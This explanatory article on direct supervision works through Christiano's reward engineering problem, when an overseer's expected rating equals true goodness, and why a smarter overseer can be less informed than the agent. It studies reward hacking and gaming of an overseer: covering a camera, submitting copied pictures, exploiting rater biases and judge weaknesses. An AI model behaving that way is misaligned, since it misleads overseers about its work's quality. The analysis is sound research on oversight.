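# Direct supervision: training an agent to maximise a stronger overseer's ratings

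## What is direct supervision?

Direct supervision is a way of training an AI system using rewards from a more capable overseer, which can be a person, another AI system, or the two working together. The overseer reads a record of what the system did and estimates how good it was, and training adjusts the system to earn higher estimates. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described the scheme in 2016 as one of three ways to get a reward for tasks where nobody can write down a score.

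Direct supervision uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the *reward*. The system being trained is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, and the actions are pieces of text or commands to a computer. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and its *transcript* is the record of everything the agent saw and did. A learning algorithm uses the reward to change the policy so that actions from high-reward episodes become more probable.

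For a board game, one line of code can compute the reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A program can also check the answer to a mathematics problem, or run a piece of software against its tests. But no one knows how to write a program that computes how well an agent has written a helpful letter, painted an original picture or kept a company's network safe from attack. The designer can instead reward something easier to measure, but then the agent learns to produce the measurement. For example, if a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no mess, it can earn as much by covering the camera as by cleaning. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for gaining a high reward through behaviour that is not good by the intended standard.

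### The reward engineering problem

An agent A acts in some environment and produces a transcript τ. An evaluation procedure turns τ into a reward r between 0 and 1, and training pushes A towards behaviour that earns a high r. Christiano asked how to design this procedure so that A earns the most reward by making good decisions. He called this the reward engineering problem, following Daniel Dewey, who introduced the phrase in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014).

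To make the problem tractable, Christiano assumed a second agent, H, that is smarter than A and makes good decisions. He allowed the procedure to call on H any number of times and to use any other tools, leaving the question of efficiency for later.

Assuming a smarter, well-meaning overseer is a lot to assume, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that nobody is smarter than. The reason to grant it is that people might be able to build such overseers in stages. Christiano (2017) sketched the procedure in slides from a talk. An expert trains a weak agent, the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the cycle repeats with the pair in the expert's place. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed a method of this kind called iterated amplification, which builds up a training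 signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier subproblems. They tried it only on algorithmic tasks. Within such a programme, the reward engineering problem concerns a single stage, and asks whether an overseer that is already good can train a somewhat weaker agent that is also good.

When H is available, the simplest approach is direct supervision, in which H judges what A did. In the two alternatives, H does the task itself. Imitation learning then trains A to produce similar transcripts, while inverse reinforcement learning infers H's goals from its behaviour and rewards A for achieving them.

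### The training loop

Suppose A has to fix a bug in a shop's payment software. It reads the bug report and some files, runs tests, edits the code and writes a short note on what it changed. H then reads the whole transcript and gives it a rating r, say 0.7. A learning algorithm uses r to update A's parameters, and A moves on to its next task. Over many thousands of tasks, A's behaviour shifts towards what H rates highly.

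A single rating of 0.7 is hard to use, since it might be excellent for a difficult fault and poor for an easy one. A common remedy is to have A attempt the same task several times and compare each rating with the average. If four attempts get 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and the differences from it are +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.4. The algorithm then makes the choices in the first three attempts a little more likely and those in the fourth much less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which several of the experiments below use, works this way but also rescales the differences.

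In symbols, write θ for A's parameters and π_θ for its policy. Training tries to maximise the average rating

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,r(\tau)\,]$$

and it does so by moving θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,(r(\tau)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,]$$

where b is a baseline such as the average rating for the task, and log π_θ(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities that A gave to the actions it took. Neither line contains U, the true goodness of the behaviour by the standard that H is trying to apply. A's training touches U only through r. If H makes a mistake that A can anticipate, the algorithm will push A towards the mistake exactly as hard as it pushes towards real quality.

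H's job is in one respect easier than writing a reward function. H only has to judge the transcript in front of it, and can take its time, while a programmer needs a formula that works quickly on every transcript A could produce.

### A rating is partly a forecast

H cannot tell from the transcript whether the repaired payment software will still work next month, or whether the change will make some later repair harder, so it has to predict. Its rating therefore combines a prediction about the results of A's behaviour with a judgement of how good those results would be, and H can be wrong about either.

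Waiting for the outcome and rewarding that instead of a forecast might work for a payment bug, but some actions matter mainly for their effects decades later. A person who cares only about human happiness may want an agent to help with basic science now because it will one day improve cancer treatment, and nobody can train an agent on forty-year episodes. Christiano saw no real option except to include the overseer's long-run expectations in the reward. The operators can partly reduce the reliance on forecasts by letting the action go ahead, watching what happens for a while, and giving H the early results along with the transcript. Beyond that point, H's foresight limits the training, because A gets no reward for benefits that H does not expect.

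### Comparing two actions instead of scoring one

Anyone who has marked essays knows that putting a number on a single piece of work is awkward. The right number depends on what else the writer could have done. Scores also have to be sensitive, or A gets no credit for small improvements, and at the same time consistent from one day to the next, and these demands pull against each other. Christiano suggested that H could compare two actions instead. For simplicity, take episodes that consist of a single action. H supplies a function C(a, a′), positive when a is better and negative when a′ is better, with

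$$C(a,a')=-C(a',a).$$

A function with this property is antisymmetric: swapping the two actions flips the sign and changes nothing else.

Judging two actions together reduces the error in comparing them. Suppose H's score for an action is its true goodness, plus an error e from H's view of the whole situation (H is in a gloomy mood, or overrates how urgent the bug was), plus a smaller error specific to the action. If H scores a today and a′ tomorrow, e takes two different values, and the gap between the scores includes the difference between them. If H looks at both actions together, e is the same for each and cancels out. Christiano's example was whether a cup of coffee does Alice any good. One could estimate her happiness a year from now with and without the coffee, then subtract. If the true effect is 0.01 and each estimate is typically off by 0.1, independently, the difference is typically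 off by about 0.14, fourteen times the true effect. Asking directly whether the coffee helps avoids most of this error, provided that H's error in a comparison shrinks as the two options become more alike. We can hope this is true of overseers, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

Recent work supports the complaint about absolute scores. *QUEST* (2026) trained agents to research a question and write a report, using an *AI judge*, a language model that rates another model's output. The judge also scored a reference report for each task as an anchor. In a preliminary test without the anchor, roughly half of the agent's reports scored close to 1. Scores that bunch together like this can't guide training, because the optimiser treats two responses with the same score as equally good, even when the judge prefers one of them (*LLM-as-a-Coach*, 2026). Some methods ignore the size of the scores.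 GOPO, a baseline in *MatrixReward* (2026), keeps only the rank order of the attempts within each group.

With comparisons, A no longer has a fixed quantity to maximise, and training becomes a game. Two players propose actions a and a′ and receive rewards C(a, a′) and C(a′, a), which always sum to zero. A single learning system can play both sides. If H's comparisons come from an underlying score V, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), each player does best by proposing the action with the highest V, and the game gives the same answer as ordinary scoring.

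H's comparisons can run in a circle, which happens easily when H is a committee. Suppose one member ranks three repairs x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. By majority vote, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. No action is best, but the game still has an equilibrium, in which each side picks each repair a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. In general, A never uses an action at equilibrium that does worse against every rival than another action it could have proposed, because a proposer would gain by switching to the other action. This guarantee covers only the options A can think of, and all of them may be bad. Swamy (2024) built a training method on preferences of this kind. It optimises on pairwise comparisons directly, whereas the standard approach first fits a reward model to them, and it is meant to cope with the circular preferences that often appear when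 several people's judgements are pooled.

Strengths of preference raise a further problem because A is uncertain about H as well as about the world. H could express them in a fixed unit, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. If a 1% chance of swapping a′ for a is worth one dollar to the user, then a is better by 100 dollars. But suppose A thinks there is a small chance that H will come to regard dollars as worthless. Every decision would then be worth an enormous number of dollars, so A would focus on that unlikely case at the expense of all the others. Christiano advised choosing a unit whose value stays fairly stable, such as a mix of the user's time and income.

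### What ratings cost

An overseer smarter than the agent will usually be more expensive to run. Suppose one episode of A's behaviour costs 1 unit, one rating costs k units, and H rates a fraction f of the episodes. The average cost per episode is then 1 + kf. With k = 10, this is 11 units if H rates every episode, 2 if H rates one in ten, and 1.1 if H rates one in a hundred. Christiano's rule of thumb is therefore that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent must rate fewer than a tenth of the episodes. Otherwise the overseer costs more than the agent, and developers who use a cheaper and worse reward will get ahead.

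Human raters increase the cost by far more than a factor of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) described using human feedback directly as the reward as prohibitively expensive, and instead used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

Learning from the other 99% of episodes is the problem of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes but has to do well on all of them. Discarding the unrated episodes makes learning very slow. It is better to train a predictor of H's ratings and use its output on the episodes H doesn't rate; *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made such predictors, called reward models, the centre of a research programme. The agent may also discover easily observed signs of a good rating for itself. A cleaning robot whose real reward is a long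 inspection by its owner could learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result fairly well, and later that visible dirt does too. As long as the occasional full inspections continue, the robot gains little by sweeping dirt under the rug, because this only makes visible dirt a worse predictor of the inspection result. In one variant, the agent may also choose which episodes H should rate.

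It is an open question how much the unrated episodes can help. A handful of ratings may not contain enough information to determine what H wants, in which case no method of using the unrated episodes will recover it.

AI judges have made direct supervision look less expensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total judging cost of about $12 over 50 training steps, on a set of 402 prompts of which four fifths were for training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to what Christiano had in mind, with GPT-4o, a large commercial model, as the expensive overseer. GPT-4o marked 500 answers to science questions against lists of criteria, which cost about $2.43. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's marks from the internal activations of a small language model (1.7 billion parameters),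 and used its predictions to reward every answer from a 4-billion-parameter agent. The agent's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the agent reached 0.594. That judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long, because the judging ran in parallel and the rest of the work stayed the same. The scores should be discounted somewhat, since GPT-4o also did the final grading. In a blind check, however, team members preferred the trained agent's answer to the untrained one's in 72 of 100 cases.

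### How current training resembles the scheme

Training on ratings is now common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score. AI judges can replace the human raters. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes using AI judges either to label preferences for a reward model or to supply the reward directly while the agent trains.

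For open-ended tasks the judge commonly works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula. The judge decides for each criterion k, with weight w_k, whether the response satisfies it, and the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,[\text{criterion } k \text{ satisfied}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

where the bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take a rubric with two merits worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −2. A response with the first merit and the fault gets (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

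This is the loop described above: the agent acts, a rater reads what it did and gives a score, and training updates the policy. A rubric judge has less freedom than H, though, because its criteria are fixed in advance, whereas H answers the open question of how good the behaviour was, including its consequences. Many judges also score only the finished response. Judges for agents that operate a computer come closer to rating a transcript. *SeekJudge* (2026), for example, trains such agents on a judge's verdict on each attempt at a task in an ordinary desktop application.

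The larger departure is in who rates the agent. Christiano assumes that H is smarter than A. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model that supplied the rewards had fewer than half the agent's parameters, although it had learned to rate from a stronger model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the agent rate its own work against expert rubrics. *DRACO* (2026) tried both GPT-5.4 and the agent itself as the judge on long tasks. The agent applied rubrics nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but did not do the judge's other two jobs well. Some work does use stronger raters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) mostly pairs agents with judges one to sixteen times their size.

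A strong rater may be unnecessary, because checking work is often easier than doing it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that a rater for agents that write software needs to be good at verification but need not be an expert. But that experiment used the ratings to select examples for the agent to learn from, and left reinforcement learning on the ratings for later work. An agent that learns from selected examples is under much less pressure to find the rater's weak spots than one that trains against the ratings for thousands of steps.

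Christiano argues that direct supervision works only if H is better informed than A about what is good, meaning that H knows everything A knows that is relevant to U. This condition concerns knowledge more than size or general skill.

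## When does the expected rating equal the expected goodness?

A acts before H rates, so training can at best teach A to pick the action with the highest average rating, given what A knows when it chooses. If every action's average rating equals its average goodness, that action is also the best one for U. Christiano claimed that the two averages are equal when H is better informed than A. For A, predicting H's estimate of goodness is then the same as predicting goodness.

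### The derivation

$I_A$ is everything A knows when it chooses, and $I_H$ is everything H knows when it rates. U(a) is the true goodness of an action a, and r(a) is its rating. E[U(a) | I_A] is the average goodness of a over all the situations that look the same to A, weighted by their probability.

The derivation needs three assumptions. A and H have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. H gives its honest estimate as the rating, so r(a) = E[U(a) | I_H]. And H knows everything A knows, possibly with more besides. Then

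$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(a)\mid I_A\,]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid I_H]\;\big|\;I_A\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[\,U(a)\mid I_A\,].$$

The first step replaces the rating with its definition. The second uses the law of iterated expectations, just as a school calculates the average mark for a year group from the average of each class, weighted by class size. Here the year group is the set of situations that A thinks possible, and the classes are the smaller sets into which H's extra knowledge divides it. This works because every class lies wholly inside the year group. If A knows something H doesn't, some of H's classes contain pupils from other year groups, and the class averages no longer give the average A needs.

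The equality has to hold for every action open to A. A looks for the action with the highest expected rating, so if the equality holds for 999 actions in 1,000 and H badly overrates the other one, A will take it.

The derivation also treats A and H as ideal reasoners who have already drawn every conclusion their evidence supports. A real overseer can have all the data and still not know a logical fact, such as the solution to a puzzle, because finding it takes computation. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* looks for a similar law for limited reasoners. It starts from the idea that an estimator should estimate its own expected error as zero, given the arguments it has already considered, but the group found important drawbacks in the obvious way of formalising this.

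### A hunch and a check

Suppose A is still repairing the shop's payment software and considers rewriting one function. The rewrite is worth 1 if it fixes the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and half of such rewrites succeed. From thousands of earlier repairs, A has a hunch about whether this one will work, which is not recorded in the transcript. Such hunches are right 70% of the time. H will run its own check, which is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of A's. In 1,000 such rewrites, the cases divide as follows.

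| A's hunch | H's check | Rewrites that succeed | Rewrites that fail | Rating if H knows both | Rating if H knows only its check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | favourable | 315 | 15 | 0.955 | 0.9 |
| favourable | unfavourable | 35 | 135 | 0.206 | 0.1 |
| unfavourable | favourable | 135 | 35 | 0.794 | 0.9 |
| unfavourable | unfavourable | 15 | 315 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

Say the hunch is favourable. Of the 500 rewrites in the top two rows, 350 succeed, so A's estimate is 0.70. H's check will come out favourable in 330 of the 500, or 66%. If H knows the hunch as well as its own result, A expects a rating of

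$$0.66\times 0.955+0.34\times 0.206=0.70,$$

exactly its own estimate. A has no idea which of the two ratings it will get, and one of them is very low, but on average they are right.

If H knows only its own check, A expects

$$0.66\times 0.9+0.34\times 0.1=0.628.$$

Suppose A could instead apply a small patch that both A and H know to be worth 0.65. The rewrite is better, at 0.70, but its expected rating is lower than the patch's. Training therefore teaches A to apply the patch, which is worse by 0.05 on average. This happens even though H is much more accurate than A. H's check alone has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for A's hunch.

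H's ratings go wrong here because they average over rewrites that A has already ruled out. Among all 500 rewrites that pass the check, 90% succeed, but that figure includes 170 about which A had a bad feeling. More generally, if H's check is right with probability q and A's own estimate is p, then A expects a rating of

$$\tfrac12+(2q-1)^2\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

With q = 0.9 the factor $(2q-1)^2$ is 0.64, so the expected rating is about a third closer to one half than A's estimate is. This raises the expected ratings of bad rewrites. After an unfavourable hunch, A's estimate is 0.30 and the expected rating is 0.372, so A would choose the rewrite over a patch worth 0.35. The good rewrite would have a higher expected rating than the 0.65 patch only if H's check were right more than 93.3% of the time.

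H can't always infer A's hunch from A's behaviour. Suppose H assumes that A attempts the rewrite only after a favourable hunch, and so rates every attempted rewrite 0.955 or 0.206. If the patch is worth 0.65, the assumption is correct. A expects a rating of 0.70 for the rewrite after a favourable hunch, so it rewrites, and 0.46 after an unfavourable one, so it patches. But if the patch is worth only 0.40, A attempts the rewrite after an unfavourable hunch too, since 0.46 is more than 0.40. H's assumption is then false, and A gets credit for a favourable hunch it didn't have.

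### More informative is weaker than better informed

H's check is more informative than A's hunch in a precise sense. The mathematician David Blackwell ranked one source of evidence above another when someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. Take the result of H's check and reverse it one time in four. The outcome is right 70% of the time, just like the hunch:

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70.$$

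A Bayesian revises probabilities by the standard rules and chooses the option with the highest expected value. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) states that a Bayesian does at least as well with the higher-ranked source in any decision. So someone who had to choose between H's check and A's hunch should always take the check. But the ranking doesn't help A, because A's hunch is separate evidence that H lacks.

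The expected rating would equal the expected goodness if the hunch were a noisy copy of the check. For example, A might have learned a rough version of the same test that gives a different result a quarter of the time. The accuracies stay at 70% and 90%, and H still doesn't see the hunch. After a favourable hunch, A expects a favourable check with probability 0.75, and so a rating of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which is exactly the expected goodness.

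In the second version, learning the hunch would not change H's estimate, because H's own result already contains everything in the hunch that bears on the rewrite. The derivation needs only this much:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(a)\mid I_H, I_A\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,U(a)\mid I_H\,].$$

This is the exact sense in which H has to be better informed than A. H doesn't need to know everything A knows, as long as the missing information wouldn't change H's estimate. We can't tell whether the condition holds from H's and A's individual accuracies alone, because these are the same in both versions of the example.

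Blackwell's guarantee also depends on the user handling evidence correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* argues for a rough converse, that an agent who always benefits from more information must be a Bayesian. An overseer that misreads evidence could therefore give worse ratings after an item is added to $I_H$.

### When A and H start from different beliefs

The common prior is the least realistic of the three assumptions. Without it, the average of H's ratings depends on two sets of beliefs. A forecasts what evidence H will see, using A's beliefs, and H judges the action in the light of that evidence, using H's. In symbols A maximises

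$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\,\mathbb{E}_H[U(a)\mid I_H]\;\big|\;I_A\,\big],$$

which Christiano described as a hybrid of the two parties' expectations.

Go back to the independent hunch and check, and let H know both. A still thinks that half of all rewrites succeed, but H thinks 80% do. They agree on how reliable the hunch and the check are. After a favourable hunch, H will give 0.988 if the check is favourable and 0.509 if it isn't. A thinks the first has probability 0.66, so it expects

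$$0.66\times 0.988+0.34\times 0.509=0.825.$$

The rewrite is worth 0.70 by A's own prior and 0.903 by H's prior with the same hunch and no check, but A acts on a number that matches neither.

A theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen, stated in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), explains why the hybrid falls between the two. The theorem concerns two people who start from different beliefs about some quantity. Under certain conditions on their beliefs and on the evidence, each expects better evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own on average. The conditions hold automatically when the quantity has only two possible values, as it does here. A would expect a rating of 0.903 if H's check were uninformative, 0.825 if it were right 90% of the time, about 0.72 if it were right 99% of the time, and 0.70 if it were perfect. Different priors therefore do the most harm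 when H has little evidence, such as when it rates an action for effects that will appear decades later.

So far we have used A's beliefs in place of the facts, but a trained agent learns from the ratings it actually receives. This experience corrects A's forecasts of H's evidence but doesn't change how H judges that evidence. Suppose H is right and 80% of rewrites succeed. Favourable checks will then be more common than A first thought, and A will learn that the ratings after a favourable hunch average 0.903. If A is right and only half succeed, those ratings will average 0.825 however long training goes on, and A will attempt the rewrite although a patch worth 0.75 was the better choice.

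### Errors that A cannot predict

Knowing everything relevant that A knows is enough to make the two averages equal, but it isn't necessary. Define the predictable error for action a as

$$b(a)=\mathbb{E}[\,r(a)\mid I_A\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,U(a)\mid I_A\,],$$

that is, how much A should expect H to overrate a. In the example with the independent hunch, b is −0.072 for the rewrite and 0 for the patch. Nothing else about H's accuracy matters to A's choice. If H's ratings miss by 0.3 in either direction, and A can't tell which, then b is zero and A chooses correctly. An overseer that is never off by more than 0.05 can still mislead A if A knows which way each error will go.

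Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that maximising H's rating is equivalent to maximising U from A's perspective if the rating is an *efficient* estimate of U relative to A. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines estimates as efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way they will err. The article compares such estimates to the share prices of large companies, which are often wrong, sometimes by a lot, though anyone who claims to know that a major stock will rise 10% next month is almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, a superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if we could work out that its estimate was going to be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate first.

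One commenter on the article tried to turn this into a proof. The commenter assumed that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than we can, and concluded that we can never predict an error it hasn't already removed. The second assumption fails in direct supervision. In the rewrite example, H corrects every bias it knows about and is more accurate than A, but A can predict the −0.072 because A has the hunch.

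H can sometimes remove a predictable error without learning what A knows. Suppose that H, still ignorant of the hunch, stops giving its honest estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 and gives 1.125 after a favourable check and −0.125 after an unfavourable one. These are absurd as estimates of something that lies between 0 and 1. But after a favourable hunch, A now expects

$$0.66\times 1.125-0.34\times 0.125=0.70,$$

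and after an unfavourable one it expects 0.30, also correct. The new ratings stretch H's estimates by just enough to cancel the shrinkage. (To keep ratings between 0 and 1, H can compress the whole scale, giving 1 and 0 to the rewrites and 0.62 to the 0.65 patch. The order of A's options stays the same.) So if H may know less than A, honest estimates aren't necessarily the best ratings.

However, this trick works only if H knows how often its check fails and the failure rate is the same for every rewrite A could attempt. If A can find a kind of rewrite that usually fools the check, the predictable error comes back, larger than before. H must also stretch the ratings much further when the check is weak. A check that is right 55% of the time requires ratings of 5.5 and −4.5, and A would need a very large number of them to learn anything. If H has no evidence at all about the thing A knows,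 stretching the ratings cannot help.

A predictable error is also harmless when it is the same for every action, because it doesn't change the order of the actions. Rating by comparison cancels such shared errors, as in the coffee example.

### How much a small error can cost

Suppose the predictable error is at most e in either direction for every action. Let a* be the action that is best given what A knows, and â the one with the highest expected rating. Write u(a) for E[U(a) | I_A] and ρ(a) for E[r(a) | I_A]. Then

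$$u(\hat a)\;\ge\;\rho(\hat a)-e\;\ge\;\rho(a^*)-e\;\ge\;u(a^*)-2e.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because A chose â for its rating. A therefore loses at most 2e by following the ratings.

A can lose nearly this much if H underrates the best action and overrates another. With e = 0.1, H might rate an action worth 0.70 at 0.60 and an action worth 0.51 at 0.61. A then takes the second action and loses 0.19. The same reasoning shows that the loss is at most b(â) − b(a*), the difference between the two actions' errors, which is a tighter limit. In the example of the rewrite and the patch, e is 0.072, so the first limit is 0.144. The tighter limit is 0.072, and the actual loss was 0.05.

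The bound is reassuring because H doesn't have to know everything relevant. If H knows almost everything, A's choices will be almost as good as they could be. But e is the largest error over all the actions that A can find, including strange ones that no one has tried. An overseer might rate every repair that a human programmer would think of to within 0.02 of its true value, but give 0.9 to some obscure code that A knows is worth 0.1. For that overseer e is 0.8, and the bound is too loose to be useful. H's designers also can't determine e by measuring H's average error on a sample of ordinary work, because A's search may find actions unlike those in the sample.

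### Trusting an expert

Philosophers have studied a closely related question, which is how your opinions should relate to those of someone you regard as an expert. The simplest answer is to adopt the expert's opinion once you hear it. Applied to ratings, this means that if A were told that the rating would be x, A's own estimate of U would become x:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(a)\mid r(a)=x,\,I_A\,]=x\quad\text{for every }x.$$

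If this condition holds, the equality follows because A's current estimate is the average of the estimates it would have after hearing each possible rating, and those estimates are the ratings themselves. The condition always holds if H shares A's prior and knows everything relevant that A knows, because A then has nothing to add to H's estimate.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call principles of this form Reflection, and list many earlier versions, including one by Haim Gaifman in 1988. They argue that Reflection is too strong. An expert may be unsure whether its own opinions are the ones to trust. If so, nobody can satisfy Reflection towards it, because learning the expert's opinion gives you information the expert lacked, namely that this is its opinion.

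They propose instead that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather have the expert make it for you, using the expert's opinions, than make it yourself. They call this Value, and prove it equivalent to a condition on estimates: if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. Both conditions are also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This last result covers measures that score estimates of one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures that score an expert's opinions as a whole.

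Value sounds like exactly what an overseer should have, but direct supervision needs something else, as an example from Dorst and colleagues shows. A thinks a repair is as likely to work as not. H will give 0.9 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Whichever is true, H's figure is closer to the truth than A's 0.5, so A should gladly let H make any decision about the repair. But A expects a rating of

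$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2=0.55.$$

A patch that both know to be worth 0.52 would therefore lose to a repair worth 0.50. H can be unsuitable even when it is certain what its own opinions are. Suppose that, of four equally likely cases, H knows in the first that the repair works and in the last that it doesn't. In the middle two, H can't tell which case it is in and says 0.6, although the repair works in just one of them. The average rating is again 0.55, yet H is certain what its own opinions are, and Dorst and colleagues show that one should still prefer its decisions about the repair.

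One condition can hold without the other because of when H looks at its evidence. If someone hands a decision to H, H looks at its evidence before choosing, whereas an agent trained on ratings chooses first and gets H's opinion afterwards. An overseer can therefore be well worth consulting and still be the wrong one to supply A's reward. The difference is large in the example with the hunch and the independent check. After a favourable hunch, A could let H choose between the rewrite and the 0.65 patch, and H would rewrite if its check was favourable and patch otherwise. The expected result is 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.65 = 0.851, far better than the 0.70 from always rewriting. When A chooses for itself and H only rates, A ends up with 0.65.

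The failure also runs the other way, since ratings can be right on average and come from someone whose advice is worse than useless. Dorst and colleagues describe what they call an anti-expert. Suppose exactly one of two repairs works, and A has no idea which. H gives 0.2 to the one that works and 0.8 to the one that doesn't. A expects 0.5 for each, which matches its own estimate, so for the moment the ratings do no harm. But let A acquire a hunch that makes it 70% sure of the first repair. It now expects

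$$0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.8=0.38$$

for the first and 0.62 for the second, and it chooses the one it believes to be wrong. Checking that the averages agree for an ignorant agent therefore says little about what will happen to a knowledgeable one. They have to agree given everything A knows at the moment it acts.

### Why calibration is not enough

People who test an overseer usually look at its *calibration*. Ratings are calibrated if, among all the transcripts that get a rating of x, the average goodness is x:

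$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid r\,]=r.$$

This resembles the condition in the last section, but it leaves out $I_A$. It applies to someone who knows only the rating, while A knows much more and has to choose before the rating arrives.

The overseer with the 90% check is perfectly calibrated. Of the rewrites it rates 0.9, 90% succeed, and of those it rates 0.1, 10% do. Comparing its ratings with outcomes therefore won't reveal any error. Someone would also have to sort the rewrites by A's hunch to notice that H underrates the ones A feels good about and overrates the rest.

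Conversely, ratings can be badly calibrated even when A can't predict their errors. Suppose 100 transcripts are each worth exactly 0.5, and H's ratings add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If A can't predict the noise, it expects a rating of 0.5 for every transcript, which is what each one is worth. But the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating will average about 0.75. Anyone who picks the top-rated transcript and believes its rating will overestimate its worth by about 0.25 on average.

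H's ratings can't always be both calibrated and right on average from A's point of view. If H knows only its own check, ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 are calibrated but predictably wrong from A's point of view. Ratings of 1.125 and −0.125 are right on average from A's point of view, but they aren't calibrated. No rating based on the check alone can distinguish successful from failed rewrites while meeting both conditions. Once H also knows the hunch, its honest estimates meet both.

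Whether the noise in H's ratings of the 100 transcripts does lasting harm depends on its source. If H draws fresh noise each time, averaging 100 ratings of the same transcript reduces the typical error from 0.1 to 0.01, and the errors in A's ratings average out over a long training run. A fixed reward model, or an AI judge that always responds to the same text in the same way, repeats its error. A may be unable to predict that error at the start, in which case it does no harm, but A learns during training which transcripts H overrates. If one of the 100 always scores 0.75, A will come to prefer it to a new transcript that is worth 0.6 and that H rates correctly.

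## Why is a smarter overseer not always better informed?

When A picks an action, it gains information about the action that nobody else has. The computation that gave A a reason to prefer this action to the others is evidence about how good the action is. H starts with only the action. H may be able to do everything A can do, and faster, but still never carry out that particular computation.

Suppose A has to write down the product of two primes above 80. It picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes 8633. H sees only 8633 and has to look for factors. If it tries the primes in order, it succeeds on the 24th. With primes of several hundred digits, A can still multiply them in an instant, but there is no known way for H to find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

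The derivation in the last section treated A and H as ideal reasoners, which left out logical facts, such as the fact that 8633 is 89 × 97. Because of such facts, H can have all of A's data and still be less well informed than A.

The problem gets worse because A chooses what to compute. Suppose A is repairing the payment software again and considers a hundred possible edits, of which five would work. It traces the fault to one line and submits an edit that it knows will work. If H can only tell that edits of this general kind work 5% of the time, its honest rating is 0.05, while A's estimate is close to 1. H might easily have traced the fault too if it had known where to look. But A needs to find only one argument, while H, to be sure of knowing whatever A knows, would need to find every argument that A could have found about any edit A might have submitted.

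### The copied picture

Christiano's example is an agent that has to draw a picture when originality matters a great deal. Say a polished original is worth 0.9, a plain original 0.5, and a polished copy (somebody else's picture with a few changes) 0.1. A needs to look at only one existing picture to make the copy, but H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it was original. The transcript may not help H either, because it won't show the source if A memorised it during earlier training.

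Suppose H can't trace sources and thinks that 20% of polished pictures are copies. Its honest rating for any polished picture is

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74.$$

An agent that copies well but paints badly can make only a polished copy or a plain original. The overseer rates the copy 0.74 and the original 0.5, so the agent copies, and the result is 0.4 worse than the original would have been. In the last section's terms, the predictable error is 0.64 for the copy and 0 for the original.

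H may still be calibrated, since copies could really make up 20% of the polished pictures it rates if most come from agents that can paint. H could become more suspicious of polish, but that would penalise those agents.

A doesn't need a theory of H's weaknesses to end up copying. Training makes copies more common simply because they get higher ratings.

The same thing can happen with H's biases. If H overrates confident writing, A may learn to write confidently even without good grounds. Christiano hoped that such tricks would work only while H didn't know how A produced the action. If H learned that A had picked a phrase because H overrates it, H could correct for this, especially since H is smarter. On this view, an exploited bias is another case where A has relevant information that H lacks. That seems too hopeful about some biases, since people still see optical illusions after someone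 has explained them, but an overseer that still feels impressed may be able to lower its rating anyway.

### When A can prove that its work is good

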